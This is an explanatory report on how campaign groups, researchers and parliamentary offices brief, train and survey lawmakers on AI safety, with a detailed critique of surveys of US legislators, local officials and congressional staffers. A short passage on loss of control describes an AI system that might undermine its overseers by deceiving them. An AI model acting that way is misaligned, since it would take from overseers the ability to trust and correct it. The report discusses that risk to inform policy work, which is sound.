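# Engaging sitting lawmakers and their staff on AI safety: surveys, briefings and training programmes

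## Why do lawmakers need outside help with AI, and what forms does it take?

Charities, think tanks, universities and campaign groups in several countries try to get legislatures to deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They survey lawmakers, brief them privately, train their staff and introduce interested lawmakers to each other. Here, a lawmaker is a sitting member of a national, state or devolved legislature, elected or appointed, such as a US senator, a member of the Scottish Parliament or a life peer in the House of Lords. A staffer is someone a lawmaker or legislative committee employs to research, draft and advise. Elected members of county, city and township governments are local officials, a separate group with different powers. Most of the evidence about this work comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, with some from Canada.

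Lawmakers need outside help with AI partly because they have so few staff. One member may have to vote on pensions, fisheries, defence and AI in the same month, with only a handful of employees to help. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that a member of the House of Commons (an MP) usually has three to five staffers, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. García Martínez works for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, and held these briefings between late 2024 and May 2025. García Martínez also reports that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for small jobs such as help with a speech. That percentage is one campaigner's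 impression, and people who accept a meeting about AI are not a random sample of Parliament. The office sizes are more reliable, and they are enough to explain much of the need for outside help.

In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* (June 2026), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes congressional aides who come to him saying only, "my boss wants to do something on AI." By then, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills since the start of the year, and two members of Congress had released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for the most capable models. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that lawmakers' lack of expertise is a much older problem than AI. Representative democracy deliberately fills legislatures with amateurs. In a parliamentary system, civil servants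 do more of the work of developing policy, whereas Congress has to write the laws itself.

Someone will explain AI to these offices in any case. Transformer reported that company briefings fill the gap, and several MPs and their aides told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about the benefits of AI. Kosar thinks legislators lack a broker who can help them see "what they're not being told".

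### What AI safety covers

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including misuse by people and loss of human control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said the government's AI Security Institute works on both kinds of risk, naming AI that helps someone develop a chemical or biological weapon and autonomous systems that escape control. The House of Lords Library, which writes background papers for peers, described two forms of loss of control in a paper for a January 2026 debate. People might stop supervising systems that decide too quickly or too opaquely to follow, or a system might actively undermine its overseers, perhaps by deceiving them. A system might do this because someone designed it to or because of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with human intentions or values. Experts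 disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk, according to the Library's paper. The gravest warnings concern superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, and extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people.

Lawmakers do not keep to these boundaries. When the MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, he defined the subject as AI that could directly harm or kill people, through weapons, cyber-attacks, biological threats or escape from human control. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, colleagues soon raised chatbots that give mental health advice, the quality of sign language translation and gender bias on LinkedIn. These are all real AI issues, but a group that counts every mention of AI as attention to safety will overestimate its own impact.

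### How Congress lost its technical adviser

Congress once employed its own staff to explain technology to lawmakers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) traces the idea to the early 1960s, when Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees got their expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. "The Congress has no source of independent scientific wisdom and advice," Bartlett said. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide that independent advice.

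The Office of Technology Assessment was designed to earn the trust of both Republicans and Democrats. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on its governing board. A study could begin only if a committee chair or the board requested it, or if the director proposed it after consulting the board. Congress capped the staff at 143 for most of the office's last decade, and they relied heavily on outside contractors. They set out the considerations without recommending a policy, and over two decades produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Transformer reports that the office cost $22m a year when it closed, while the Congressional Research Service puts its 1995 budget at $21.3m because it includes a late cut of $0.7m.

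Critics said that the office's reports took too long for the pace of legislation, that some were biased, and that other agencies could do the same work. The charge of duplication was central in 1995, when a new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich removed the office's funding as it shrank the government. Congress never repealed the law that established the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again. The House tried to do this in 2019 with $6m, but the final budget included no money for it. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100m a year. That is tiny compared with federal spending, but Kosar points out that voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.

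Part of the old mission has passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which Kosar calls "better than nothing". The team started with 49 people, and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025. By the time of that report, the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and it had given more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. Staff from 59 members' offices had attended its talks in a House office building, though Congress has 535 voting members.

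GAO's capacity may not keep growing. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that GAO's budget had been flat since 2024, and that even the increase the agency wanted would leave its whole workforce about 10% smaller than at the end of 2024. The testimony also lists the 44 technology assessments that GAO had finished or begun since 2019. Eight have AI in the title, on subjects such as drug development, cybersecurity and the environmental and human effects of generative AI. None has loss of control in its title. Titles are only a rough guide to contents, but the list probably doesn't include an assessment devoted to that subject.

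### In-house advice in Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany modelled its office on the American one and still has it. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, hires a research institute on five-year contracts to run its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB), and the same institute in Karlsruhe has run it since 1990. Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, explains that the parties must agree on the topics by consensus, so that a majority cannot block a subject the minority wants studied. About every 18 months, committees and party groups submit 40 to 50 requests, and TAB has the resources for around 12. Grunwald, who heads the office, concedes that most of its 200-odd reports have had only an indirect influence, though a study of nanotechnology led the Bundestag in 2003 to call for research into the health risks.

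TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023) came out in April 2023, two months after it was commissioned and less than five months after the chatbot's launch. This partly answers the old American complaint about slowness.

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) dates from 1989 and is much smaller than GAO's team. Its head, Bennett, writes in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026) that 13 permanent staff and a rotation of doctoral students can write about 30 major briefings a year. Each briefing takes three to six months and contains no conclusions or recommendations of POST's own. The parliamentary libraries handle quicker requests. Bennett says members' demand is hard to meet in time.

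These services have a reputation for having no agenda, which no campaign group can offer, but that also limits what they can do. POST and TAB work from topics that a board or committee has discussed, and they do not press a member for a decision at the end of a meeting. Inside and outside advice also overlap. The House of Lords Library's paper on loss of control summarised proposals from the campaign group ControlAI and from two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND, so peers who read only this neutral paper still met the campaigners' case.

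### Four ways to help from outside

In a survey, organisers ask lawmakers or staffers what they know, fear and would support. The organisers learn more than the respondents do, though published results can also help persuade lawmakers, for example by showing that most of their colleagues are worried.

Training takes the most time. Courses, boot camps and fellowships can last from an afternoon to a year or more, and they mostly reach staffers, who do the reading and drafting.

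A briefing is a meeting, usually under an hour, in which outsiders explain an issue to a lawmaker or staffer. ControlAI's briefings last 45 minutes. A small team can hold many of them, and each one reaches the person who votes, but 45 minutes is a short time to explain AI safety to someone who doesn't know terms like "misalignment".

The fourth method is helping lawmakers work together, through cross-party groups, joint letters, shared draft bills or contacts between legislatures. The outsider mostly organises, and lawmakers persuade each other. In practice the methods overlap. García Martínez, for example, tries to end every meeting by asking which colleague might also be interested.

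### Education and lobbying

Many of the organisations that do this work are charities, and American tax law distinguishes between educating lawmakers and lobbying them. The tax agency, the IRS, regards a group as attempting to influence legislation if it contacts legislators or their employees to propose, support or oppose a law. Holding educational meetings and handing out educational materials does not count. The IRS judges whether a communication is direct lobbying by its principal purpose. Charities may lobby a little, but the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* explains that the statute requires lobbying to form "no substantial part" of what they do. Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* recommends one of several exceptions to nonprofits as a way "to maximize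 their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses". Other countries have their own rules.

The distinction between education and lobbying is clear at the extremes. Explaining how an AI system might deceive the people testing it is education, and asking for a vote against a particular bill is lobbying. But both can happen in one meeting. ControlAI's briefings explain the risk and then ask the lawmaker to support a campaign statement, a short public text that acknowledges extinction risk and calls for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. The speaker clearly wants legislation, even though no bill is under discussion.

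A talk can influence lawmakers and their staff even if it asks nothing of them, because the speaker chooses an issue frame, the aspect of a subject that a message puts first. An hour on economic competition with China will leave a staffer with different questions from an hour on loss of control. The talk's legal category determines how a charity reports its spending, but not whether the talk was fair. To judge fairness, it is more useful for a lawmaker to know who paid for the meeting and what they want to happen next.

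### The ladder of outcomes

Organisations in this field report very different things as success, from meetings held to laws passed. It helps to place them on five rungs:

- **Contact.** A meeting takes place, a staffer attends a course, an office answers a survey.
- **Knowledge.** The lawmaker or staffer understands something new, and still does some weeks later.
- **Stated position.** The lawmaker says something in public that others can quote back, for instance by signing a campaign statement.
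- **Action in the legislature.** This includes questions, speeches in debates, hearings and bills. Policy attention, the time and action that a legislature gives an issue, shows up mostly here and partly on the rung below.
- **Enacted law.**

The early stages of engagement are easier to reach and to count, which is one reason they appear in so many annual reports. Knowledge is the exception, because measuring it takes a test and lawmakers are rarely tested. Lawmakers can also skip stages, as when a member who knows nothing about AI signs a statement as a favour to a friend.

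It is even harder to work out what caused a step. Bennett cites a 2023 review by Ouimet and colleagues that found three main uses of research in legislatures: to make a decision, to think about a problem, and to serve a strategic or political purpose. A lawmaker who quotes a briefing in a speech may be using it for the third purpose, having made up their mind long before. Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI, a campaign group, for help in preparing the December 2025 debate, but the transcript does not show whether he would have held it anyway. The debate also did not produce a law. The chair of the Commons science committee told members that the secretary of state had promised legislation where it was needed but had not committed to an AI bill.

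A hypothetical MP, Ruth Calder, illustrates where outreach can stall. She has four staffers and a hospital closing in her constituency. After a campaign group's third email, an aide arranges a 45-minute meeting, where Calder asks good questions. A month later she can still explain to a constituent that developers train AI systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line. The group has therefore reached the second rung, though it has no way of knowing this. Calder does not sign its statement, because her party has no position on superintelligence and she does not want to be the one to set it.

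In the spring, Calder signs after two colleagues do, and the group adds her name to its website. For the next seven months she says nothing about AI in the Commons, because she uses every question she can get to ask about the hospital. Then the aide drafts a written question on loss of control, and a minister replies that the government takes the matter seriously and is keeping it under review. Calder then puts her name to a backbencher's bill on testing advanced models, but the session ends before the bill gets its second reading.

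## How do you survey people in office, and how far can the answers be trusted?

The campaign group that briefed Ruth Calder could only have learned what she remembered a month later by asking her. To find out what a whole legislature thinks about AI, you can send every member the same questions, which costs almost nothing by email. It is harder to get enough of them to reply and to work out whether those who replied think like those who didn't.

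In December 2021 three political scientists emailed all 7,355 US state legislators and invited them to fill in an online questionnaire about state AI policy. They got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, about 2% of those invited. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports the results alongside four case studies of state AI laws and reprints the whole questionnaire. The survey followed an email experiment on ways of framing AI, described in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

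### Getting past the office inbox

A survey needs a list of people and their contact details. This is easy to compile for a state or national legislature because members' official addresses are public, but the lists go out of date. Fisher and Herrick (2012), in *Old versus New*, surveyed state legislators just after the 2008 elections and found that many departing members' email addresses had already stopped working. Below state level, there may be no existing list. Morgan, Roman and colleagues (2023), in *So You Want to Survey a State Legislator?*, had to build their own list of New Jersey's elected and appointed officials from public information.

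Lawmakers may not see a survey emailed to their official address, even when the address works. Morgan and colleagues' survey should have been easy to get answered. It took under five minutes, asked only for demographic details such as race and gender, and carried out a state law that 109 of the 120 legislators had voted for. After two rounds of email, only 24% had answered. The researchers then phoned the offices that hadn't replied, where chiefs of staff and aides confirmed that members seldom opened their official email. With the aides' help, the response rate rose to 55%. Some of the first aides they reached were reluctant, so the callers began to stress that the form contained no political or policy questions. Someone surveying lawmakers about AI can't offer that reassurance. Jacobson and colleagues also sent their invitations by email, and got no answers from New Jersey.

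They call their 2% response rate typical, but other surveys of state legislators have done much better. For the *2002 State Legislative Survey*, Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2008) posted questionnaires to all 7,430 state legislators, followed up with two letters, and reported a response rate of 40.1%. Fisher and Herrick compared post with email by randomly assigning legislators in 26 states to one or the other. About 32% answered by post and 11% online.

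Politicians are even more likely to respond when interviewed in person. Vis and Stolwijk (2020), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, compared 342 surveys of politicians and candidates in 58 countries. After they allowed for country, year, type of politician and survey project, online surveys had response rates 23 percentage points below face-to-face ones, and postal surveys 21 points below. Vis and Stolwijk also collected advice from 23 researchers who do this work, most of it about persistence. The researchers recommend making a good first contact, following up by phone, and continuing until someone gives a firm no, which can take six to nine attempts. They also advise against busy periods such as December, when the AI survey went out, although most US state legislatures are not in session then.

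It is less clear whether politicians are getting harder to survey. Vis and Stolwijk found no decline in response rates between 1987 and 2017. Krause, Fatemi and colleagues, in *What is the future of survey-based data collection for local government research?*, found a marked decline in surveys of city and county officials between 2010 and 2021, especially online. Both findings could be right, because Vis and Stolwijk studied large, recurring projects with established reputations, while most of the surveys that Krause and colleagues reviewed went to unelected municipal staff. Krause and colleagues mention survey fatigue and worries about cybersecurity as possible reasons for the decline, and recipients may ignore an unsolicited email with a link for either reason. When they posted paper questionnaires to cities that had ignored four emails, each extra completed survey cost more than $25.

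A familiar sponsor probably helps to get replies. Karoub's *Local officials in Michigan report plummeting engagement with residents despite myriad methods* describes a survey that has tracked local officials' views for over a decade and that got answers from 72% of the jurisdictions it covers in 2025. A recurring poll of Ohio's legislature asked six questions about AI in March 2026, and 40 members replied, about 30% of the seats (Axios, *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, 2026). Walgrave and Joly (2018) surveyed politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that party leaders and ministers were less likely to take part than regional politicians.

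### Who answers, and who finds out

The aides who can get a survey in front of a lawmaker can also fill it in themselves. Jacobson and colleagues allowed this. Their first question accepted both state policymakers and their staff, and their second asked for the respondent's position. They published percentages that combine the two groups and described all the respondents as state legislators, so "65% of state legislators" is more accurately 65% of the offices that replied.

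How much it matters if an aide answers for the member depends on the purpose of the survey. An aide may give a better account of the office's position than a member who has never thought about AI, and may also draft the member's questions and bills. But an aide can only guess how worried the member is, and may report their own worry instead. Vis and Stolwijk recommend asking at the end whether a politician or a staffer completed the form. This is only useful if the researchers then publish the two groups' answers separately. Vis and Stolwijk also pass on an older tip to keep the invitation simple and general, because a detailed one encourages the politician to hand it to a specialist on the staff.

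Politicians have good reason to worry about who will see their answers. Some legislators who turned down Fisher and Herrick's survey said they feared opponents would use their words out of context. Jacobson and colleagues promised to release only aggregate results that nobody could tie to a person or an office. This guarantees confidentiality, which is weaker than anonymity. The researchers knew who had answered, since they took each legislator's party from other records rather than from the form.

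Knowing who responded let the researchers compare the 129 with all 7,355 legislators, since a politician's party, sex, chamber and years in office are public. In a truly anonymous poll, the organisers know only what respondents disclose about themselves. The promise also limits what researchers can publish. With 129 offices in 44 states, the average state has about three respondents, so a table of answers by state would identify some of them to any colleague who knew they had taken part.

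### What the questions allowed people to say

Before asking for opinions, Jacobson and colleagues defined AI as computer systems that do things which usually require human intelligence, such as diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam and running factories. They named self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, social media algorithms and industrial robots as important issues. This description was reasonable in 2021, but it also led respondents to think about particular kinds of risk. A legislator who then called AI's "social and ethical risks" a major concern was probably thinking of privacy or biased policing. The answer is not evidence of concern about loss of control or extinction, which the questionnaire didn't cover.

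Several of the main questions were forced choices. On timing, respondents could agree that it was too soon to regulate because too little was known, or that "the risks of waiting to regulate AI are too large" and regulation should start now. Someone who thought states should never regulate AI had to pick "too soon" or skip the question. In another question, respondents chose between the view that AI's benefits are tremendous and its risks easy to handle, and the view that its risks are a major concern. Many people believe both that the benefits are tremendous and that the risks are serious, and they could only choose the second view. Forced choices do have the advantage of stopping respondents from agreeing with everything. When Jacobson and colleagues simply asked whether AI should be "carefully managed", 96% agreed.

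An unticked box on the list of possible laws is hard to interpret. Respondents ticked every kind of legislation they would support, and 45% ticked mandatory risk assessments for certain AI products. The other 55% may have opposed the idea, had no view or been in a hurry.

### What the 129 offices answered

Overall, 65% wanted regulation to start now, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed on how strong government's role should be. Among Republicans, 53% preferred government to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal regulation, and 8% would leave companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building government's own expertise in AI.

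| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support data privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labour | 30% | 18% |
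| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Jacobson and colleagues also asked respondents to rank seven groups by how much policymakers should listen to them about AI. The parties differed most on private companies, which Republicans ranked a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Republicans also ranked members of the public higher, while Democrats ranked international bodies and, less clearly, the federal government higher. Both parties ranked academics and think tanks highly. In general, they averaged second place among Democrats and third among Republicans. Both parties put them second on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competitiveness.

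That last result deserves less weight, because the people ranking academics had just agreed to do academics a favour, and legislators who distrust universities could easily have deleted the email. The finding that Republicans and Democrats disagree about companies is more reliable, because it is harder to see how the choice to take part would have produced it.

All these answers date from the winter of 2021–22, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the time, the offices surveyed mostly knew AI as a component of other products. The 65% can't be treated as current, because AI has changed a great deal since then and many of the legislators surveyed have left office.

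### Sampling error, weighting and the people who didn't answer

Suppose the 129 offices had been a random draw from all state legislators. Chance alone would still make the 65% uncertain. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 129) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 57% and 73%. The margin may be slightly wider than that, because not everyone answered everything. Only 91 respondents completed all 12 of the core questions, this one among them, and 91 answers would give a margin of 10 points. *Partial non-response in political elite studies* points out that researchers seldom disclose how many people skipped each question, and that skipping does more damage in small samples.

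Comparisons between the parties are less reliable, since each party is only part of the sample. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error on a difference between them is roughly 17 points. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is well above that margin, but the 12-point gap on automating labour could be chance. Findings of agreement are also less certain, because a survey this small would usually miss a real ten-point difference between the parties on whether to regulate now.

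The 129 respondents were not a random sample. Republicans made up 65% of them and 54% of all state legislators. A random sample of this size would include that many Republicans less than 1% of the time, though Jacobson and colleagues describe the excess as slight. The sample otherwise looks much like the whole population. Women made up 32% of it and 31% of all legislators, and respondents had served an average of 5.5 years, compared with 6.1 for all legislators.

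Weighting can correct the party imbalance. The method is to count each party's answers in proportion to its real share of seats. If the few independents count with the Democrats, support for formal regulation in the sample was

(0.65 × 38%) + (0.35 × 67%) ≈ 48%

and with the true party balance it becomes

(0.54 × 38%) + (0.46 × 67%) ≈ 51%.

This turns a narrow minority into a narrow majority, which would change the headline, but the change is well inside the margin of error. Weighting by party would barely change the share who called the risks a major concern (73%), because the parties answered that question similarly.

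The calculation assumes that the Democrats who answered think like the Democrats who didn't, and likewise for Republicans. If they don't, the result has non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from people who do not. Its size is

bias = share who did not answer × (average among those who answered − average among those who did not).

With 98% not answering, nearly the whole of any difference between the two groups ends up in the result.

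Legislators interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, since the invitation was to a survey about AI policy. Suppose a fifth of the 7,355 legislators follow AI closely, in equal proportions in both parties. If 5% of these 1,471 people answer the survey, that makes 74 responses. If just under 1% of the other 5,884 answer, that makes 55. Suppose also that 80% of the interested group want regulation to start now, but only 45% of everyone else. The survey would then report 65%, as Jacobson and colleagues did, while the true figure for all legislators would be 52%. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the published results rules them out. The error could also run the other way if the interested legislators were mostly enthusiasts for the technology. The margin of error would still be 8 points, because it measures only the chance variation from sampling. Weighting by party wouldn't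 correct the error, because both groups in this example have the same party balance. The researchers would have to weight by interest in AI, and no public record lists that for every legislator.

A low response rate does not always make a survey unreliable. Pew Research Center (2017) found that American telephone polls with low response rates could still measure political attitudes accurately once pollsters had adjusted them to match the population. Fisher and Herrick's postal survey had nearly three times the response rate of their online one, yet it was no more representative. But Pew could check its results against other surveys with high response rates, and nobody has such a benchmark for legislators' views on AI. Fisher and Herrick could compare only traits on record, such as age and party.

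The reason people don't respond also affects how biased the results are. *Survey Nonresponse and Mass Polarization* reports that as response to public polls falls, politically engaged people with more polarised views make up more of the sample. The paper also discusses a reply by Mellon and Prosser, who argue that the bias depends on whether pollsters fail to reach people or people refuse to cooperate. In a legislature, an aide who deletes every survey unread adds little bias about AI, while one who reads the invitation and decides that AI isn't worth the member's time adds a good deal, but surveyors can't tell the two apart from outside.

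Researchers might do better, for the same effort, to approach far fewer people, drawing 200 legislators at random and phoning their offices repeatedly. If 55% took part, as in New Jersey, that would give 110 answers and a margin of error of about 9 points, almost as good as the email survey's. Non-responders would make up 45% of the sample instead of 98%, so the same difference between responders and non-responders would cause less than half the bias. A survey with policy questions would probably not reach 55%. Even at 30%, researchers could compare offices that answered at once with those that agreed only on the sixth call, to get some idea of how the offices that never answered might differ.

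### Surveys as a form of engagement

A survey can also affect the people who take it. In the three to five minutes it takes to answer, an office that has never discussed AI has to decide whether its state should regulate it. Jacobson and colleagues' form listed ten kinds of AI legislation that respondents might like to see introduced, from limits on facial recognition to funding for research, and some respondents may have met a few of those ideas there for the first time. No one has measured whether this has a lasting effect on the offices that took part, but any effect from such a short form is probably small.

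A survey is likely to be more useful to an organiser for finding interested offices than for measuring opinion. Jacobson and colleagues asked what would help respondents deal with AI, offering a choice of expert information, contacts with other legislators and stories of AI's effects on people. At the end, they invited anyone who wanted the final report to leave an email address. Promising a report is standard advice for surveys of politicians, who often can't properly accept payment. A campaign group could use the same questions to list lawmakers and aides who care enough about AI to want to read more, along with what each would find useful. Non-response makes the survey's percentages less reliable, but it helps with this task because the offices that answer are the ones most worth calling. The group would have to tell respondents in advance that it planned to call them, or it would break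 the promise of confidentiality that persuaded them to answer.

A sponsor with a cause has a stake in the result, because it can quote a figure such as "two-thirds of state legislators want to regulate AI now" to the next legislator. It can influence that result in many ways without inventing anything, such as choosing which worries to mention before the key question or sending extra reminders to friendly offices. It can also decline to publish a survey that comes out badly, and readers won't know the survey took place. Lawmakers may adjust too, by telling a group what it wants to hear or by ignoring its email because they know what it will ask for next.

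Jacobson and colleagues declared no specific funding and no conflicts of interest, and they printed every question, so readers can criticise their choices. A campaign group can also disclose its funding and interests and print its questions. It can settle those questions and its plan to publish before the first answer arrives, and let an independent pollster hold the data. These steps cost money and might produce an unwelcome result, but they would also help whoever surveys the same offices next. An aide who answers what looks like an academic survey and gets a sales call a week later is unlikely to open another.

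## What do officials and staffers say about AI when they are asked?

Since 2022, researchers and pollsters have surveyed American local officials, congressional staffers and national security practitioners about AI, and one pollster has surveyed a sample of British MPs. The most careful survey covered local officials, who have the least influence over advanced AI. Only one survey is known to have included a question about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, and its respondents were national security practitioners, few of whom had ever worked in Congress.

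### Local officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) analyses two surveys by CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys elected officials for researchers. CivicPulse drew random samples of officials from American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents, and asked the same questions both times. It collected 524 complete responses in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

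Random selection doesn't rule out non-response bias. Hatz and colleagues checked the places their respondents served against population and voting data and found the samples somewhat representative. They warn that the results may not hold for state or federal policymakers, and it is easy to see why. Most of these officials didn't expect AI to be their job: 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about it in the next few years. In the paper's summary, 52% said they did not feel well enough informed to make such decisions, against 30% who did. (The main text puts the first figure at 54%.)

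The local officials surveyed expected more harm than good from AI between 2025 and 2050. Large majorities expected more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%), and smaller majorities expected a higher chance of war between great powers (56%) and a weaker American democracy (53%). Nearly half (48%) expected local job losses, while 17% expected gains. Innovation (62%) and local transport and infrastructure (51%) were the only areas where a majority expected improvements. The list of 17 possible impacts did not include loss of control or extinction, so the survey can't show whether local officials worry about either.

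Hatz and colleagues also asked whether government should regulate AI. The table shows the share who agreed and the margin of error for each change, calculated with the usual formula for two random samples.

| Officials who agreed | 2022 | 2023 | Change (points) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% | +18 | ±6 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 | ±8 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 | ±8 |

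The overall rise remained statistically significant after Hatz and colleagues adjusted for party, age, education and other traits. The difference between the parties' rises was not significant after the same adjustments. The rise was probably larger among Republicans than among Democrats, but this is less certain than the overall rise.

Asked about specific federal policies, 80% of officials favoured stricter data privacy rules, 76% favoured retraining for workers at risk from automation, and 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair". That last phrase is broad enough to cover self-driving buses and biased benefits algorithms as well as what campaigners call AI safety. Universal basic income was the only policy that a majority (58%) opposed.

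Republicans supported most of these policies less than Democrats did, although the two parties expected much the same harms. The 2021–22 survey of state legislators found a similar pattern. If that pattern holds for lawmakers generally, a briefing that convinces a Republican of the risk may still not persuade them to support a new regulator.

### What two waves can show about ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT between the two waves may explain the 18-point rise in support. Chance is unlikely to explain a change that large. A shift in party balance doesn't explain it either, because the 2023 sample contained slightly more Republicans (59%, up from 55%), which should have lowered support.

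But CivicPulse questioned different people each year, so its surveys can't show whether any individual official changed their mind. Elections between the surveys also replaced some of the officials who held office in 2022.

A bigger problem is that every official in the country was exposed to ChatGPT's release, so the researchers had no unexposed group to compare the rise against. GPT-4, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and rival chatbots from Microsoft and Google also came out in the same months, along with extensive press coverage. Hatz and colleagues accept that they can't rule out other influences.

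Only one survey predates ChatGPT's release, so we also can't tell whether support was already rising. If it had been rising by ten points a year anyway, ChatGPT and everything else that was new would account for only eight of the 18 points. Two or three earlier surveys would have settled this. Asking in both years about regulating an unrelated technology, such as drones, would also have helped show whether officials had simply become more supportive of regulation in general.

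Hatz and colleagues found no significant change between the years in any of the officials' other views, which covered 17 expected impacts and support for 15 specific policies. They conclude that these views remained stable, but that may be too strong. Each official saw only five of the 15 policies, to keep the questionnaire short, so there are about 170 answers per policy per year, and the margin of error on any change is roughly 11 points. Hatz and colleagues also adjusted their tests because they ran so many, which they acknowledge makes real changes easier to miss.

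All officials were asked one question about impacts, on the overall effect of AI up to 2100. The share giving a negative answer rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, while the positive share fell from 37% to 22%. The question was also the outcome measure for an experiment within the survey, so what officials had just read may have influenced some of their answers. Still, the 20-point rise in negative answers suggests that they had become more pessimistic about the long run, though the survey couldn't show which harms they had in mind.

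Hatz and colleagues think it reasonable to expect further jumps in support for regulation as AI advances. One jump is weak evidence for that, and with 74% already in favour, support has less room to rise. The second survey wave is also more than three years old, which is a long time in AI.

### Congressional staffers

Polls of congressional staffers are more recent, but much harder to assess. The news outlet Punchbowl News runs a recurring poll of senior staffers called *The Canvass Capitol Hill*. In the April 2026 edition, 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the Congress that ends in January 2027, while 48% expected a farm bill, 43% expected protections for children online and 37% expected a law on cryptocurrency markets.

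Republican staffers were more hopeful than Democratic ones about the AI framework (18% versus 5%) and about every other bill on the list, so the gap probably reflects which party controlled Congress more than anything about AI.

The question was about what staffers expected, which is a poor guide to what they or their bosses want, because supporters and opponents of a federal framework can both think it unlikely. An earlier edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, published by May 2024, asked about both. Only 13% of staffers thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, but 63% said the member they worked for considered it important for that Congress to prioritise legislation on AI's potential risks (71% of Democratic staffers and 55% of Republican ones). Another 14% said their member considered it unimportant.

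That 63% figure is about as close as anyone has come to polling Congress itself on AI risk, but it is second-hand, and "potential risks" could mean anything from fake videos to extinction. It is also easy to call an issue important when the question doesn't ask which other issues should get less attention. The staffers' own forecast suggests that, for many members, AI was a lower priority than business already on the calendar.

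The wording and the forecast period both changed between the two editions, so the drop from 13% to 11% does not show that confidence fell. The slides with these results give no sample sizes, but if 100 staffers had answered each edition, the margin of error on the change would be about 9 points.

The mood may have shifted since April. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) described a new urgency among some members in September, after repeated grim warnings from industry leaders. Even then, the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted the companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for Congress to act immediately. Most members were about to leave Washington until after the November election.

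In another poll, Capitol Pulse, CNCT asked congressional staffers who should regulate AI. HillFaith, a website that covers congressional staff, reports in *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* that 57% of respondents supported a "reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation. Support was almost identical among Republican staffers (57.5%) and Democratic staffers (57%), although President Trump was then pushing to block most state rules. Another 37% wanted only federal regulation, 3% wanted only state regulation, and 3% wanted regulation by executive order.

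Those four answers add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no way to say "don't know" or "no regulation". If the questionnaire used the word "reasonable", that would have tilted the result too, since few people would reject a reasonable combination. The agreement between the parties is still notable, because a flattering adjective seems unlikely to have affected Republicans and Democrats equally. Two staffers could also both support a mix but disagree sharply about which rules belong to the states.

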